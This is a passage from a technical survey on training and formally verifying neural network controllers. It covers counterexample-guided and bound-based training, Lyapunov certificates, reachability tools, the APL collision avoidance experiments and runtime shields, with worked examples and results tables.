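\+ 10 × average of max(0, V(next x) − V(x) + margin) over the other states with V(x) ≤ 1

The second part has a larger weight because it is harder to satisfy. When the loss reaches zero, the complete verifier Marabou searches for a state that violates a condition. If it finds one, the team samples several points around it, adds them to the training data and trains again at a learning rate 50 times lower. The added points and the lower learning rate are meant to stop the networks from fitting only the counterexample while nearby states still fail.

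Mandal and colleagues also simplified the problem by fixing V in advance, at −10 in the goal and 1.2 in the unsafe states. The network then only has to learn V elsewhere, and the condition on unsafe states holds automatically. They tried five starting squares, extending from 1 to 5 metres on each side of the target, and did five 12-hour runs for each. Without the fixed values, only one of the 25 runs produced a proof, for the smallest square. With them, the loop succeeded for squares extending up to 3 metres on each side, but never for 4 or 5.

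To cover a larger area, the team built the proof in stages. One controller takes the spacecraft from a small square to the goal, and the next takes it from a larger square into the region that the first certificate covers. A simple rule switches between controllers. Building the five stages took a little over nine hours. Together they covered a square extending 11 metres to each side, about 13 times the area of the largest square that a single certificate covered.

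### Searching for failures before attempting a proof

A proof attempt takes much more computing time than running the networks on a batch of states, so most loops first search for failures with faster methods. In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) run up to three such searches before each call to dReal, a solver that splits the state space and bounds each piece with interval arithmetic.

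The simplest is a gradient search. It starts from many states z and moves each one uphill on the training loss L, which measures violations of the Lyapunov conditions:

z ← clip( z + 0.04·sign(∂L/∂z) )

"Clip" moves any state that leaves the box back to the box's edge. Each variable runs from −1 to 1, so 60 steps of 0.04 are enough to cross the box. The solver excludes a small ball around the target, and proofs often fail near the edge of that ball. About 30% of the starting points lie close to this edge.

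As written in the paper, this search can make a violation worse, but it can't lead from a good state to a bad one. L is exactly zero wherever the conditions hold with a margin, so its gradient is also zero and a state there never moves. Gradient ascent on the inequality itself, without the cut-off at zero, would avoid this. Hu and colleagues also offer a particle swarm, which needs no gradients. In one experiment, 1,000 candidate states move under random pulls towards the worst violations found so far. The third option is a generator network trained to output violating states.

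When these searches find no more counterexamples, dReal attempts the proof. If the proof fails, dReal returns a small box, and the loop samples new counterexamples around that box. This procedure produced certified controllers for two systems with three state variables each, the chaotic Lorenz equations and a magnet that holds an iron ball in the air.

Hu and colleagues don't assume that they know the physics, so they fit a model to measured data (300 samples for the Lorenz system and 50 for the magnet), and the certificates prove results only about that model. For noisy data, they derive a stricter condition that has to hold for every model consistent with the data and an assumed limit on the noise, so the proof also depends on that assumption.

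The other limit concerns the small ball around the target, where the proof uses a local argument that depends on how sharply the equations curve. The maximum curvature is estimated from samples. In the Lorenz example, the argument would hold even if the true maximum were eight times the estimate. In the magnet example, it would fail at about 1.5 times the estimate, so that certificate is much less secure.

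### Trainify: refining a grid where verification fails

*Trainify*, by Jin, Tian and colleagues, divides the state space into boxes and gives the network the box's lower and upper limits in each dimension instead of the exact state. The controller then takes the same action everywhere in a box, so the tool doesn't have to bound the network's output. It only has to bound the system's motion under one known action.

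One of their tasks is the mountain car, which has to build up speed to reach a hilltop at position 0.45. Its equations are

next position = p + v

next velocity = v + u − 0.0025·cos(3p)

For the box with p from 0 to 0.2 and v from 0 to 0.02, and an action u of 0.001, the next position lies between 0 and 0.22 and the next velocity between −0.0015 and 0.0189. (The paper prints a velocity range of −0.0035 to 0.0165, which does not follow from its equations.) The tool links this box to every box that overlaps the resulting region. Repeating this for every box the car might reach produces a finite graph, and a model checker can examine every path through it. This allows proofs about unlimited time, such as that the car always reaches the hilltop eventually.

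If a property fails in some box, Trainify splits the box, resumes training on the finer grid and checks again. It splits only along variables that the property mentions, to limit the number of boxes. It doesn't check whether the failure is real, because the graph doesn't show which exact starting state could lead to the failure.

Some of these failures are not real. The box above overlaps its own set of next states, so the graph contains a path that stays in the box forever and never reaches the hilltop. But the real velocity falls by at least 0.00106 at each step in this box, so any car leaves it within 19 steps. Splitting the position doesn't remove the false path, because each half still contains states with zero velocity, from which the car barely moves. The property involves only position, so Trainify would never split the velocity. It can prove this property only if the initial grid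 already has narrow enough velocity ranges.

Jin and colleagues tested six control tasks with two to four state variables. They counted each combination of network and property as one case, and proved all 16 for controllers trained with Trainify. For ordinarily trained controllers, the reachability tool Verisig 2.0 proved 8. Most of the gap arises because Verisig doesn't support the properties in 6 of the 8 remaining cases. It returned "unknown" in the other 2. Simulations found real violations in both of those and in one of the unsupported cases. Safety came with little loss of reward. Out of ten comparisons, Trainify's controller scored higher in four, the same in four and lower in two.

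The clearest advantage is that larger networks hardly slow down verification:

| Task | Hidden layers | Trainify, average per iteration | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 × 16 units | 27 s | 46 s |
| Mountain car | 2 × 200 units | 29 s | 3,709 s |
| Cart with rotating weight | 3 × 100 units | 1,132 s | 1,271 s |
| Cart with rotating weight | 3 × 200 units | 1,242 s | 6,829 s |

The number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Verifying cart-pole, which has four variables, took almost an hour per iteration. The paper gives average times but not the number of iterations, so the total time is unclear. The proofs also rely on SciPy, a general numerical library, to find the largest and smallest next states. An ordinary optimiser can stop at a local maximum. The computed set would then be too small, and the graph could lack a real transition.

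### Failures that no sampled run contains

Counterexamples are less useful when the verifier's complaint doesn't correspond to any state that training can sample. Wang and Zhu distinguish three reasons why verification of a closed loop can fail:

- The controller really reaches an unsafe state.
- The computed sets are too large and include unsafe states that the controller never reaches.
- The machine is unsafe between two control steps. A drone that flies at 10 metres per second and updates its command every tenth of a second covers a metre between updates, so it can hit a thin pole although every sampled state is clear of it.

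Reinforcement learning usually samples states only at the control steps, so it can't observe the last two. Wang and Zhu's tool, VEL, therefore trains on the sets that the reachability analyser computes, which also cover the time between steps. For a requirement of the form a·x ≤ b, the loss of a set is the largest amount by which a·x exceeds b for any state x in the set, or zero if it never does. The loss of a run is the largest loss of any of its sets.

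In one of their examples, an oscillator must end within 0.05 of zero after 120 steps. Suppose every real run ends within 0.04, but the last computed set extends to 0.08, so the loss is 0.03. No real run fails, but training can still reduce the loss by bringing the runs closer to zero or by finding a controller whose sets grow more slowly. If the loss reaches zero, the property is proved.

The analyser doesn't supply gradients, so VEL estimates them. It shifts all the controller's parameters θ a little in a random direction ω, then in the opposite direction, and runs the analyser both times. It repeats this for several directions and changes θ in proportion to the average of

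−( L(θ + νω) − L(θ − νω) )·ω

where ν is a small number. With five directions, each update needs ten runs of the analyser. Wang and Zhu found that existing tools took more than 100 seconds to analyse even a simple neural controller for the oscillator, so one update would take about 17 minutes. They use short programs instead of neural networks for this reason. The oscillator's program has one condition that selects between two linear formulas, and the final verification takes 1.7 seconds.

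VEL found provably correct programs for all 14 benchmarks. Seven passed without repair. The other seven had performed well in tests but failed verification because of approximation errors, and the loop reduced their loss to zero. For cruise control, VEL took 196 seconds in total, while Verisig needed 1,512 seconds to verify a neural controller once.

These results on false alarms are good, but the starting sets are small. The oscillator, for example, starts in a square 0.02 wide. The reward determines where the repair phase begins its search, but that phase minimises only the verification loss, so nothing prevents the reward from falling.

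### The APL collision avoidance project

Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe how researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) tried to verify a collision avoidance network over a whole state space. An earlier APL project had built a provably safe fallback controller that takes over just before a collision becomes unavoidable. But the fallback and the main controller can interfere with each other and prevent the aircraft from making progress. In the new project, Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning, the researchers therefore sought a guarantee for the network itself, which had to avoid other aircraft while deviating as little as possible from its goal.

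Kouskoulas and colleagues concluded that guaranteeing a network's outputs over a continuous input space is in general "too difficult", because the mapping from inputs to outputs is so complex. They narrowed the problem by using small networks made of linear pieces, which they could translate into formulas for a solver, and by checking only the states where the choice of action matters. They also developed a way to adjust a network's weights with a solver so that chosen inputs give the required outputs.

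Genin, Papusha and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, report the resulting experiment. Two simulated aircraft fly towards each other at equal and constant horizontal speed, and each chooses a vertical acceleration at every step. The intruder tries to cause a collision, but the other aircraft can accelerate a third harder. Its controller has two hidden layers of 16 units. The team sorted the states by what the controller can still do against the worst possible intruder:

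- In a safeable state, any action leaves a way to avoid the intruder at the next step.
- In a critical state, some actions leave a way out and others don't.
- In an unsafe state, no action guarantees a way out.

If the controller chooses a suitable action in every critical state, it avoids every collision that can be avoided with certainty. The team divided the space of relative altitude, relative vertical velocity and time to conflict into 23.2 million cubes. The solver had to check only the 185,000 critical cubes, or 0.8% of the total.

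The solver proved 21,400 of the critical cubes (11.6%) safe. More than 90% of the others contained a counterexample, so at least 79% of all critical cubes contained a real failure and at most 9% remained undecided. The proved share was low mainly because of the controller, since a better verifier could have raised it only to about 20%.

The 99.3% of the space left after subtracting the 163,600 unproved cubes is not all safe. It includes unsafe cubes, and Genin and colleagues don't say how many. A safeable cube is safe only for the next step, after which the aircraft may enter a critical cube where the controller fails. Genin writes in *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* that checking the critical set can guarantee safety for a large subset of the state space. That is true if the controller passes on the critical set, or for runs that provably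 avoid the cubes where it fails.

Only 9.9% of randomly sampled scenarios ever entered a critical cube, so a tester could see mostly successful runs from a controller that fails somewhere in most critical cubes. This rarity may also explain why the controller was so poor, since ordinary training would have contained few situations in which its choice mattered. The critical cubes with counterexamples would be an obvious source of new training data, but the published experiment included only one round of training and verification, so it does not show whether retraining would have helped.

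### Choosing points, keeping repairs and stopping

A counterexample is a single point, and retraining on it may repair only a small neighbourhood. Suppose each added point repairs a box one tenth as wide as the input space along every axis, and the failing region is half as wide as the space. With two variables, 25 well-placed points are enough, but 12 variables require 5¹², or about 244 million. Networks often generalise better than this, but it still matters whether each counterexample changes the controller's behaviour over a wide region. Mandal and colleagues sample around each counterexample to widen the repair, but they give no rule for how far away or how many points to sample.

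A repair can also create a new failure, because the same weights determine the action in many states. For example, a controller might brake at w·v, where v is the closing speed and w is 0.2. At 20 metres per second it brakes at 4, but a counterexample shows that it needs 5. Raising w to 0.25 fixes this, but also raises braking at 6 metres per second from 1.2 to 1.5. If another property limits braking at that speed to 1.4, the repair violates it. A larger network has more weights to adjust to satisfy both properties, but training doesn't guarantee that it will.

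Repairing one property can damage another. Loops usually guard against this by keeping old counterexamples in the training data and verifying every property again after each round. A final proof is then valid even if earlier repairs caused damage, so the danger is mainly that the loop keeps breaking and repairing the same properties without finishing. Trainify is designed to check all properties together, but its reported training times differ between properties of the same network, which suggests that Jin and colleagues ran a separate loop for each property. If so, their results don't show how often repairing one property damages another.

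None of these methods is guaranteed to finish. VEL's loss can settle above zero. Trainify can keep splitting boxes, and some of Mandal and colleagues' runs reached the 12-hour limit without a proof. Hu and colleagues' algorithm, as printed, has no limit on the number of rounds and can repeat without changing the networks. If dReal succeeds but the argument near the target fails, the algorithm returns to the search for counterexamples. If that search finds none, it skips training and calls dReal on the same networks again.

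If the budget runs out before a certificate is finished, the certificate proves nothing about the closed loop, even if its conditions hold almost everywhere. Staged certificates are more useful in this case because each completed stage is a full proof for a smaller starting region.

Training on counterexamples also does little to make a controller easy to verify. Once no sampled state violates the condition, the loss is zero, even if the verifier's bounds are still far too loose for a proof. Li and colleagues list this as a weakness of counterexample training, along with its need for specially designed initial networks. Hu and colleagues, for example, first train their Lyapunov function to resemble a simple quadratic. Li and colleagues report that, for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, a model trained on the verifier's bounds was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

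## Verifier-guided reinforcement learning with verified bounds

A loss built from the verifier's bounds, unlike one built from counterexamples, stays above zero until the proof succeeds. Training can lower it by making the controller safer or by finding weights that give tighter bounds.

### From a failed proof to a gradient

Suppose that a clearance g must not be negative at any state in a box B. The verifier computes a lower bound on g over the whole box, and the loss is the amount by which this bound falls below zero:

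loss = max(0, −(lower bound on g over B))

A bound of −0.3 metres gives a loss of 0.3. If the loss is zero, g is never negative in B, so the verifier has proved the property, apart from rounding errors.

Training also needs the gradient of this loss, which shows how each weight affects the bound. Linear bound propagation consists of multiplications, additions and choices between an upper and a lower line, so ordinary machine learning software can differentiate the bound. VEL, the tool in the previous section that trains on reachable sets, cannot compute its gradient this way and needs ten runs of its analyser for each estimate.

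How well the gradient guides training depends on how tight the bounds are. In the drone example, the height error changes from x to x + u, where the controller sets u = −w·x and x ranges from −1 to 1. The property requires the next error to be at most 0.3 metres in either direction. For w between 0 and 1, linear bounds give the exact range of the next error, ±(1 − w). At w = 0.5, this exceeds the limit by 0.2 metres. Raising w reduces the excess, so training raises w until the loss reaches zero at w = 0.7.

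Interval bounds treat x and u as unrelated and give ±(1 + w), so raising w increases the loss. Training therefore lowers w to 0, where the drone doesn't correct its height and the loss is still 0.7. Loose bounds can push training in the wrong direction, which is worse than failing to prove the property.

### Proofs over a growing horizon

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, apply bound-based training to whole runs of the closed loop. They want a controller that earns a high reward, stays safe in sampled runs, and is provably safe for the first K steps from every state in a starting set X₀. Their loss is

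L = L_SafeRL + λ·L_Bound

L_SafeRL is an ordinary reinforcement learning loss with a penalty for unsafe behaviour, estimated from sampled runs. L_Bound, weighted by λ, penalises overlap between the unsafe states and the boxes that alpha,beta-CROWN computes around the reachable sets.

Suppose the box for step 12 spans 2.0 to 2.6 metres in one direction and 1.0 to 1.4 metres in the other, and an obstacle spans 2.5 to 3.0 metres and 1.2 to 2.0 metres in the same directions. They overlap in a rectangle of 0.1 by 0.2 metres. Even if no real run touches the obstacle, training can remove the overlap, either by steering the machine a little further away or by changing the weights so that the computed box shrinks.

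An episode lasts 500 steps, while K is between 15 and 80, so only L_SafeRL encourages safety in the rest of the run.

Training on the full horizon from the start would be difficult because the boxes of an untrained controller may grow so large after a few dozen steps that they overlap almost everything. Wu and colleagues therefore use a curriculum that starts with a short horizon and increases it in stages up to K.

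The same weights control every step, so a change that helps at step 30 can cause a collision at step 10. To prevent this, the algorithm stores regions of starting states from which the boxes entered or nearly entered the unsafe set at any step so far, and keeps training on them. This resembles keeping old counterexamples, except that it stores whole regions and includes near misses.

Long horizons also use a lot of memory. A loop of 50 steps acts like a network 50 times as deep, and computing the gradient requires storing all of its intermediate results. Wu and colleagues divide the horizon into stages, compute a box at the end of each stage and start the next stage from that box. The gradient then covers only the last stage. For a 20-step horizon in their lane-following task, 20 epochs of training on one region took 25 seconds with stages and 186 seconds without. For a 12-variable drone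 and an eight-step horizon, training took 50 seconds with stages and 404 seconds without.

Restarting each stage from a plain box discards the relations between variables, which can loosen the bounds. Wu and colleagues argue that this loosening matters less as training tightens the bounds of each stage.

### Separate controllers for the regions that resist proof

Some starting regions remain unproved after the curriculum. The algorithm groups them by the kind of violation, such as which obstacle the boxes overlap, and trains a copy of the controller for each group. It saves every region it can now prove, together with the controller that works there, and repeats this on the regions that remain. Each round keeps the proofs from earlier rounds, so coverage can't fall, but the process isn't guaranteed to end.

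Lane following needed one controller, and the car and planar drone tasks needed two to four. On three of these tasks, a single controller had certified coverage of 97% to 99%. For the 12-variable drone, certified coverage with a single controller was only 74.7%, and adding controllers raised it to 100%.

The machine has to choose a controller based on its starting state and keep it for all K steps. If a sensor error makes it choose the controller for a neighbouring region, the proof no longer applies.

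### Results on five tasks

The tasks were lane following (three state variables), a car avoiding five moving obstacles (four), a drone in a vertical plane, once with fixed and once with moving obstacles (six), and a drone in three dimensions (12). Wu and colleagues compared their method with six existing methods for safe reinforcement learning, none of which trains for provability. They estimated empirical coverage from ten million starting states per controller. The table gives the range over the six baselines. Wu and colleagues rounded the percentages down, so 99.9% means that some runs failed.

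| Task and K | Method | Certified coverage, K steps | Empirical coverage, K steps | Empirical coverage, 500 steps | Longest horizon proved for all of X₀ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following, 80 | new | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80 | 214 |
| | baselines | 88.5–99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 7–8 | 326–383 |
| Car, moving obstacles, 50 | new | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50 | 401 |
| | baselines | 72.0–82.6% | 87.8–94.2% | 87.8–94.2% | 6–13 | 287–393 |
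| Planar drone, fixed obstacles, 50 | new | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50 | 401 |
| | baselines | 0–60.4% | 83.4–99.9% | 83.4–99.9% | 3–14 | 339–411 |
| Planar drone, moving obstacles, 50 | new | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50 | 364 |
| | baselines | 0–57.1% | 99.1–99.7% | 99.1–99.7% | 2–8 | 362–374 |
| 3D drone, fixed obstacles, 15 | new | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15 | 122 |
| | baselines | 0–41.1% | 63.6–89.4% | 21.3–88.3% | 1–4 | 79–145 |

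The planar drone with fixed obstacles is the clearest case for training on bounds. One baseline, PPO-PID, was safe from 99.3% of the sampled starting states over 50 steps, but the verifier could not prove any of its starting regions safe. Only about 0.7% of the sampled states led to collisions, so most of the gap between the two results probably comes from loose bounds. The new method was safe from every sampled state, and the verifier proved all of its starting regions safe. Its reward was 401, compared with 411 for PPO-PID, a difference well within the variation between episodes.

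The longest proved horizon makes the baselines look worse than their certified coverage does, because a single region that can't be proved safe limits the horizon for the whole set. In lane following, the baseline RESPO was proved safe for 80 steps from 99.8% of the starting regions, but its longest horizon for the whole set was 7 steps. The two measures can also rank controllers in opposite orders. For the 3D drone, one baseline had a certified coverage of 41.1% over 15 steps but a longest horizon of 1 step. Another had a longest horizon of 4 steps but a certified coverage of zero.

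The comparison doesn't show how much L_Bound contributes by itself. Wu and colleagues tested the method without the stages and without the extra controllers, but not without the curriculum, the memory or L_Bound. The extra controllers can't explain most of the gain for the planar drone with fixed obstacles, where a single controller reached 97.6%, against 60.4% for the best baseline.

### The price in reward

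In lane following, the new method earned a total reward of 214, which is 44% less than the best baseline's 383. The reward at each step is e^(−d), where d is the distance from the target state (centred in the lane, pointing straight ahead, at the target speed). Over 500 steps, a reward of 214 corresponds to a constant distance of about 0.85, and 383 to 0.27. This is a large loss in performance for raising certified coverage from 99.8% to 100%, and an engineer might prefer to keep the baseline controller and deal with the remaining 0.2% in some other way.

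Wu and colleagues regard lane following as the only task where their controller lost significant reward, but it seems to have lost some on the 3D drone too. It averaged 122 there, against 145 for the best baseline, a difference of about four standard errors with ten episodes each. That baseline was unsafe from nearly 12% of the starting states, so part of its higher reward may come from taking risks that their controller avoids. On the remaining three tasks, their controller's reward was the highest or close to it.

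### How much of a run the proofs cover

Both drones update their state every 0.02 seconds. The proofs cover the first second (50 steps) of the planar drone's ten-second episode and 0.3 seconds (15 steps) of the 3D drone's, which is 3% of its episode. In the task with moving obstacles, no obstacle moves more than about a third of its own width during the second that the proof covers.

The rest of the evidence is empirical but good. None of the ten million sampled runs per task failed within 500 steps, although the sample could have missed a small region where the controller fails.

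An operator can't extend the guarantee by reapplying it after each second, because by then the drone may have left X₀, the set of starting states. The planar drone starts within 0.1 units of height zero and flies to a target at height 0.6. X₀ is also small compared with the set of states the machine will visit. In lane following, X₀ contains speeds from 0 to 0.5, although the speed limit is 5, and it fills about 2% of the states that satisfy the three safety limits.

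Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is clearly weaker than the one an invariant set gives. They chose a finite horizon because invariant sets have been very hard to find for all but the simplest systems. The proofs by Teuber and colleagues cover unlimited time, but they require someone to derive safe rules from the physics first.

The published description of the 3D task also seems inconsistent with the reported results. One obstacle begins where the starting region ends, and the drone may start right beside it while drifting towards it at 0.05 units per second. From roughly one in 8,000 random starting states, the drone would enter the obstacle within the first step, before any controller could stop it. Ten million samples should include about 1,250 of these states, but the study reports no failures. The experiment probably used slightly different geometry.

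### Equal behaviour, different proofs

Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, dispense with the reward altogether and train only on the computed boxes. Their loss is a weighted sum of up to four main terms:

- the distance from the centre of each box to the goal
- the volume that each box shares with the goal or with an obstacle
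- the volume of each box
- the change in the box's edges from one step to the next, late in the run

Each update is a single gradient step. Training a controller for an oscillator took 45 seconds, compared with 188 seconds for an earlier method that, like VEL, estimated gradients numerically.

The first experiments use a unicycle model, which has a position and a heading and is controlled through its speed and turning rate. It has to get past two obstacles to a goal. The proof failed for a linear controller, although smaller networks are usually easier to verify. The sampled runs avoided the obstacles, but the boxes did not. The proof succeeded for a neural network with three hidden layers, where the boxes also avoided the obstacles and reached the goal in 24 steps.

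Chaudhury and colleagues trained two controllers, changing only the weight of the volume term, which was 4 for the first and 0.05 for the second. Sampled runs of the two were almost identical, but the first controller's boxes were much tighter. Training can therefore make a controller easier to verify with little change in its behaviour.

A small example shows how this can happen. Take the drone controller u = −0.5x, with x from −1 to 1, and add two identical units that cancel each other:

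u = −0.5x + 10·ReLU(x) − 10·ReLU(x)

The command is the same as before for every x, and its true range is ±0.5. But to compute an upper bound, the verifier replaces one unit by its upper line and the other by its lower line, so they no longer cancel. Even with the best slopes, the linear bounds are ±5. A reward based on behaviour is the same for both networks, whereas a loss on the volume of the boxes is lower for the plain one.

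Volume is a crude measure of tightness, though. A box of 5 by 0.01 metres has a smaller area than one of 0.3 by 0.3, but it is more likely to reach an obstacle. The volume a box shares with an obstacle has a similar weakness, because if the box lies wholly inside the obstacle, training can reduce the shared volume by shrinking the box without moving it out. In a later drone experiment, Chaudhury and colleagues add separate penalties for entering an obstacle and for coming close to one.

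The fourth term can extend a proof that covers a finite number of steps to all later steps. In one run, the box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22, which makes the step-22 box an invariant set. This set is about 5.5 units long and 1 unit wide, while the goal is a square with 1-unit sides, so the vehicle provably stays near the goal but not necessarily in it.

The drone experiment covers 20 steps of 0.4 seconds each, or eight seconds, and starts from a cube with sides of 1 unit. This is much longer than the period covered by the proofs of Wu and colleagues, but the model is simpler. It treats the drone as a point that can accelerate in any direction, with some drag, and leaves out rotation. The proof covers positions only at the steps, so a drone moving at 1.5 units per second could cross the smaller obstacle, which is 0.6 units wide, between two steps.

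Like any penalty, these terms can end above zero, and a low value for one can offset a high value for another, so a low total loss does not guarantee that the controller avoids the obstacles and reaches the goal. The final boxes still have to pass the actual tests for both.

### Splitting the state space during training

A single box is rarely enough when the property has to hold over a large state space. The 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues describes certified training on a partition. The program divides the domain into n boxes and minimises

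(1/n) × sum over all boxes of max(0, −(lower bound on g over the box))

A box adds nothing to the sum if the verifier can already prove that the property holds there. If training does not reduce a box's loss to zero, the program replaces the box with its two halves.

The small network y = p − 2q shows the effect of splitting alone. For the property y ≤ 1.2, let g = 1.2 − y. Over the whole range 0 ≤ x ≤ 2, the interval upper bound on y is 2, so the loss is 0.8. After a cut at x = 1, the loss is 0 on the left half and still 0.8 on the right, for an average of 0.4. The further cuts used earlier bring the loss to zero without any training. In practice, both splitting and training reduce the loss. More splitting allows more complicated controllers but takes more computation.

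Splitting also corrects misleading gradients. In the drone example, interval bounds on the whole range favoured a controller that does nothing. On a box with x from 0.9 to 1, the interval upper bound on the next error is 1 − 0.9w, so training correctly raises w.

Li and colleagues recommend keeping a loss on counterexamples as well, and smaller boxes make the search for them more efficient.

If the bound loss is zero on every box of the partition and the weights no longer change, the verifier has proved the property on the whole domain.

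Davydov also builds the verifier into training, using the simpler interval bounds behind the pendulum proof mentioned earlier. That proof requires a matrix to have no positive eigenvalue at any state. For each box, Davydov uses the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries to compute one matrix that bounds the matrices at every state in the box, then checks its largest eigenvalue. This takes little computation but can reject good controllers. For example, a three-by-three matrix with −1 on the diagonal and −0.6 elsewhere satisfies the condition because its largest eigenvalue is −0.4. Taking absolute values changes the −0.6 entries to 0.6, which raises the largest eigenvalue to 0.2, so the check fails.

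Changing these signs does not change the eigenvalues of a symmetric 2×2 matrix. The pendulum has two state variables, so the experiment could not have exposed this weakness. The weakness may matter for larger systems.

### Larger certified regions under disturbance

All the proofs above assume that the model of the physics is exact. Wu and colleagues replace the physics with small neural networks of 12 to 32 hidden units, because alpha,beta-CROWN handles these well. Their proofs apply to those networks and don't account for model errors, which can build up along a run as bounding errors do.

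Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, include such errors in the property. They train a pendulum controller to enlarge the region where a guarantee holds despite disturbances. In a second experiment, the guarantee holds despite actuator torque that may differ from the command by up to 25%.

The certificate is a function V, similar to a Lyapunov function. In the first experiment it has to satisfy two conditions for every state x in the region and every permitted disturbance d:

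- the next state is also in the region
- V(next x) − V(x) ≤ γ²·|d|² − |x|²

Adding up the second condition over a run cancels the intermediate values of V and leaves

sum of |x|² ≤ γ² × (sum of |d|²) + V(starting state)

The total disturbance therefore bounds the pendulum's total deviation. With γ = 100, this bound is loose. Under a constant disturbance at the maximum of 0.075 newton metres, it allows a typical deviation of 7.5 in the units of the state, so the guarantee that the pendulum never leaves the region is probably more useful.

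For the uncertain actuator, the verifier receives an extra input s between −1 and 1, and the torque error is 0.25·s times the command. A proof for all values of s covers every actuator whose error stays within the 25% limit, even if the error changes from step to step. But each such input adds a dimension that the verifier may have to split.

Unlike the other studies in this section, Junnarkar and colleagues train on sampled states and counterexamples, and use alpha,beta-CROWN only to measure the initial region and the final result. To enlarge the region, they also choose 1,024 states in a band around the edge of the initial region and penalise any that fall outside the current region.

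| Controller and method | Disturbance: area | Disturbance: verification | Uncertain actuator: area | Uncertain actuator: verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial, older verification method | 0.16 | 2 s | 0.80 | 2 s |
| Initial, alpha,beta-CROWN | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
| Initial, trained certificate | 10.8 | 33 min | 7.1 | 99 min |
| Trained, trained certificate | 12.5 | 26 min | 8.1 | 96 min |

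The paper's main result is a certified region up to 78 times as large as the older method's. Most of this gain comes from the better verifier, which makes the region 51 times as large with the same controller and certificate. Training enlarges it by a further factor of 1.5. The older method replaces each nonlinearity in the pendulum and the controller with simple quadratic bounds, which are loose over a wide range of angles.

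Training on counterexamples also made the certificate slightly harder to verify. Before training, a gradient search for violations and the verifier both gave an area of 8.2. Afterwards, the search found no violation within an area of 13.1, but the verifier could confirm only 12.5. Junnarkar and colleagues attribute the difference to looser bounds on the more complicated certificate. A bound-based loss might eliminate this difference, but they did not try one.

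The controller has two internal variables, so the certified region is four-dimensional. The table gives the area of its projection onto the plane of angle and angular velocity. A pendulum state in that projection is certified only for suitable values of the controller's internal variables.

### Training for one verifier

If a verifier is sound, its proofs about a controller are valid even if the controller was trained on the verifier's bounds and merely learned to satisfy it. For example, a proof that a drone misses an obstacle holds regardless of how training made the drone's controller easy to verify.

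Rounding errors are a greater concern with verifier-guided training because it stops improving a bound once the bound reaches zero, which may leave very small margins. An engineer can train for a margin well above zero and check the finished controller with a second verifier.

The more serious problem is that training can be biased against good controllers. The interval bounds in the drone example penalised the correction that made the drone safe, and Davydov's matrix test can penalise harmless negative entries. In a larger system, this bias would show up only as lower reward or sluggish behaviour. It may partly explain the poor reward in lane following, but no experiment separates its effect from the reward lost to safety itself.

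There is some evidence that a controller that is easier to verify with one tool is also easier to verify with another. In the robot navigation benchmark described earlier, training on small sets of states made the controller much easier to verify with both CORA and CROWN-Reach. The two tools represent sets differently, so the benefit was not limited to one way of representing sets. This evidence comes from only one task, with four state variables.

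Few of these methods have been tested on large systems. Davydov and Junnarkar and colleagues tested theirs on pendulums, and the largest system in these studies is the 12-variable drone. Its starting box is 1 unit long in one direction, 0.2 in two others and 0.1 in the remaining nine, and the verifier stops splitting when a side reaches 0.00625. Splitting every side that far would produce about 10¹⁶ boxes. Verification was feasible only because the trained controllers allowed proofs on much larger boxes, and even then the proofs covered at most 0.3 seconds.

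## What is done about inputs that remain unverified

Even verifier-guided training often leaves part of the input space unproved. The verifier's list of proved boxes still shows where the controller can be trusted. For the remaining boxes, an engineer can let another system take over, change the controller's actions, or keep the machine out of those states.

### Fallbacks and shields

A runtime fallback leaves the network as it is and adds a second system that can override it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes two designs. In a Simplex architecture, a monitor switches control to a simple, verified controller when the network can no longer be trusted. A shield checks each action the network outputs and replaces any that are unsafe.

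Both have to act early enough. At a gap of 45 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the car in the earlier braking example can still avoid a collision, because full braking needs only 40 metres. If the monitor lets the car coast for one more second, the gap falls to 25 metres and no fallback can prevent a collision. The monitor therefore has to check whether the fallback could still avoid a collision after the network's action, as well as whether the present state is safe. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) describes confusing safe states with recoverable ones as a common error in applied work.

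Some monitors compute reachable sets while the machine runs. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), over-approximating these sets makes the monitors interrupt the network unnecessarily, and the guarantee fails if the calculation doesn't finish before the next control step. An engineer can avoid much of this computation by mapping the safe regions before the machine is in use.

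### Verification-guided shielding

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) use such a map to decide when to run a shield. They tested this on two simulated tasks. In Particle World, an agent with four distance sensors chooses which direction to move (up, down, left or right) and how far. In Mapless Navigation, a robot with seven lidar beams steers towards a target.

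The team trained more than 250 controllers for each task and kept the best five. The five for Particle World had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for every one of them. A shield that checked every action prevented all collisions in further tests, but it multiplied computing time by 31 to 40, although it replaced only 8.5% of actions on average.

To run the shield less often, the team divides the input space in advance:

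1. ε-ProVe, the sampling tool described earlier, splits the space into boxes and labels each one safe or unsafe.
2. The complete verifier Marabou checks the boxes labelled safe, and any box with a counterexample becomes unsafe.
3. A clustering program merges unsafe boxes into larger ones, because Particle World had about 60,000 of them, too many to search quickly at every step. The merged boxes can include safe states, so the shield may run more often than necessary.
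4. A solver turns the unsafe boxes into a logical formula and simplifies it. The experiments left this step out because checking the boxes directly was slightly faster.
5. Another program builds the shield from the property. The shield runs only when the current input lies in an unsafe box.

| Task | Steps on which the shield ran | Computing time, shield always on | Computing time, guided shield |
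|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 29–45% | 31–40 times | 13–22 times |
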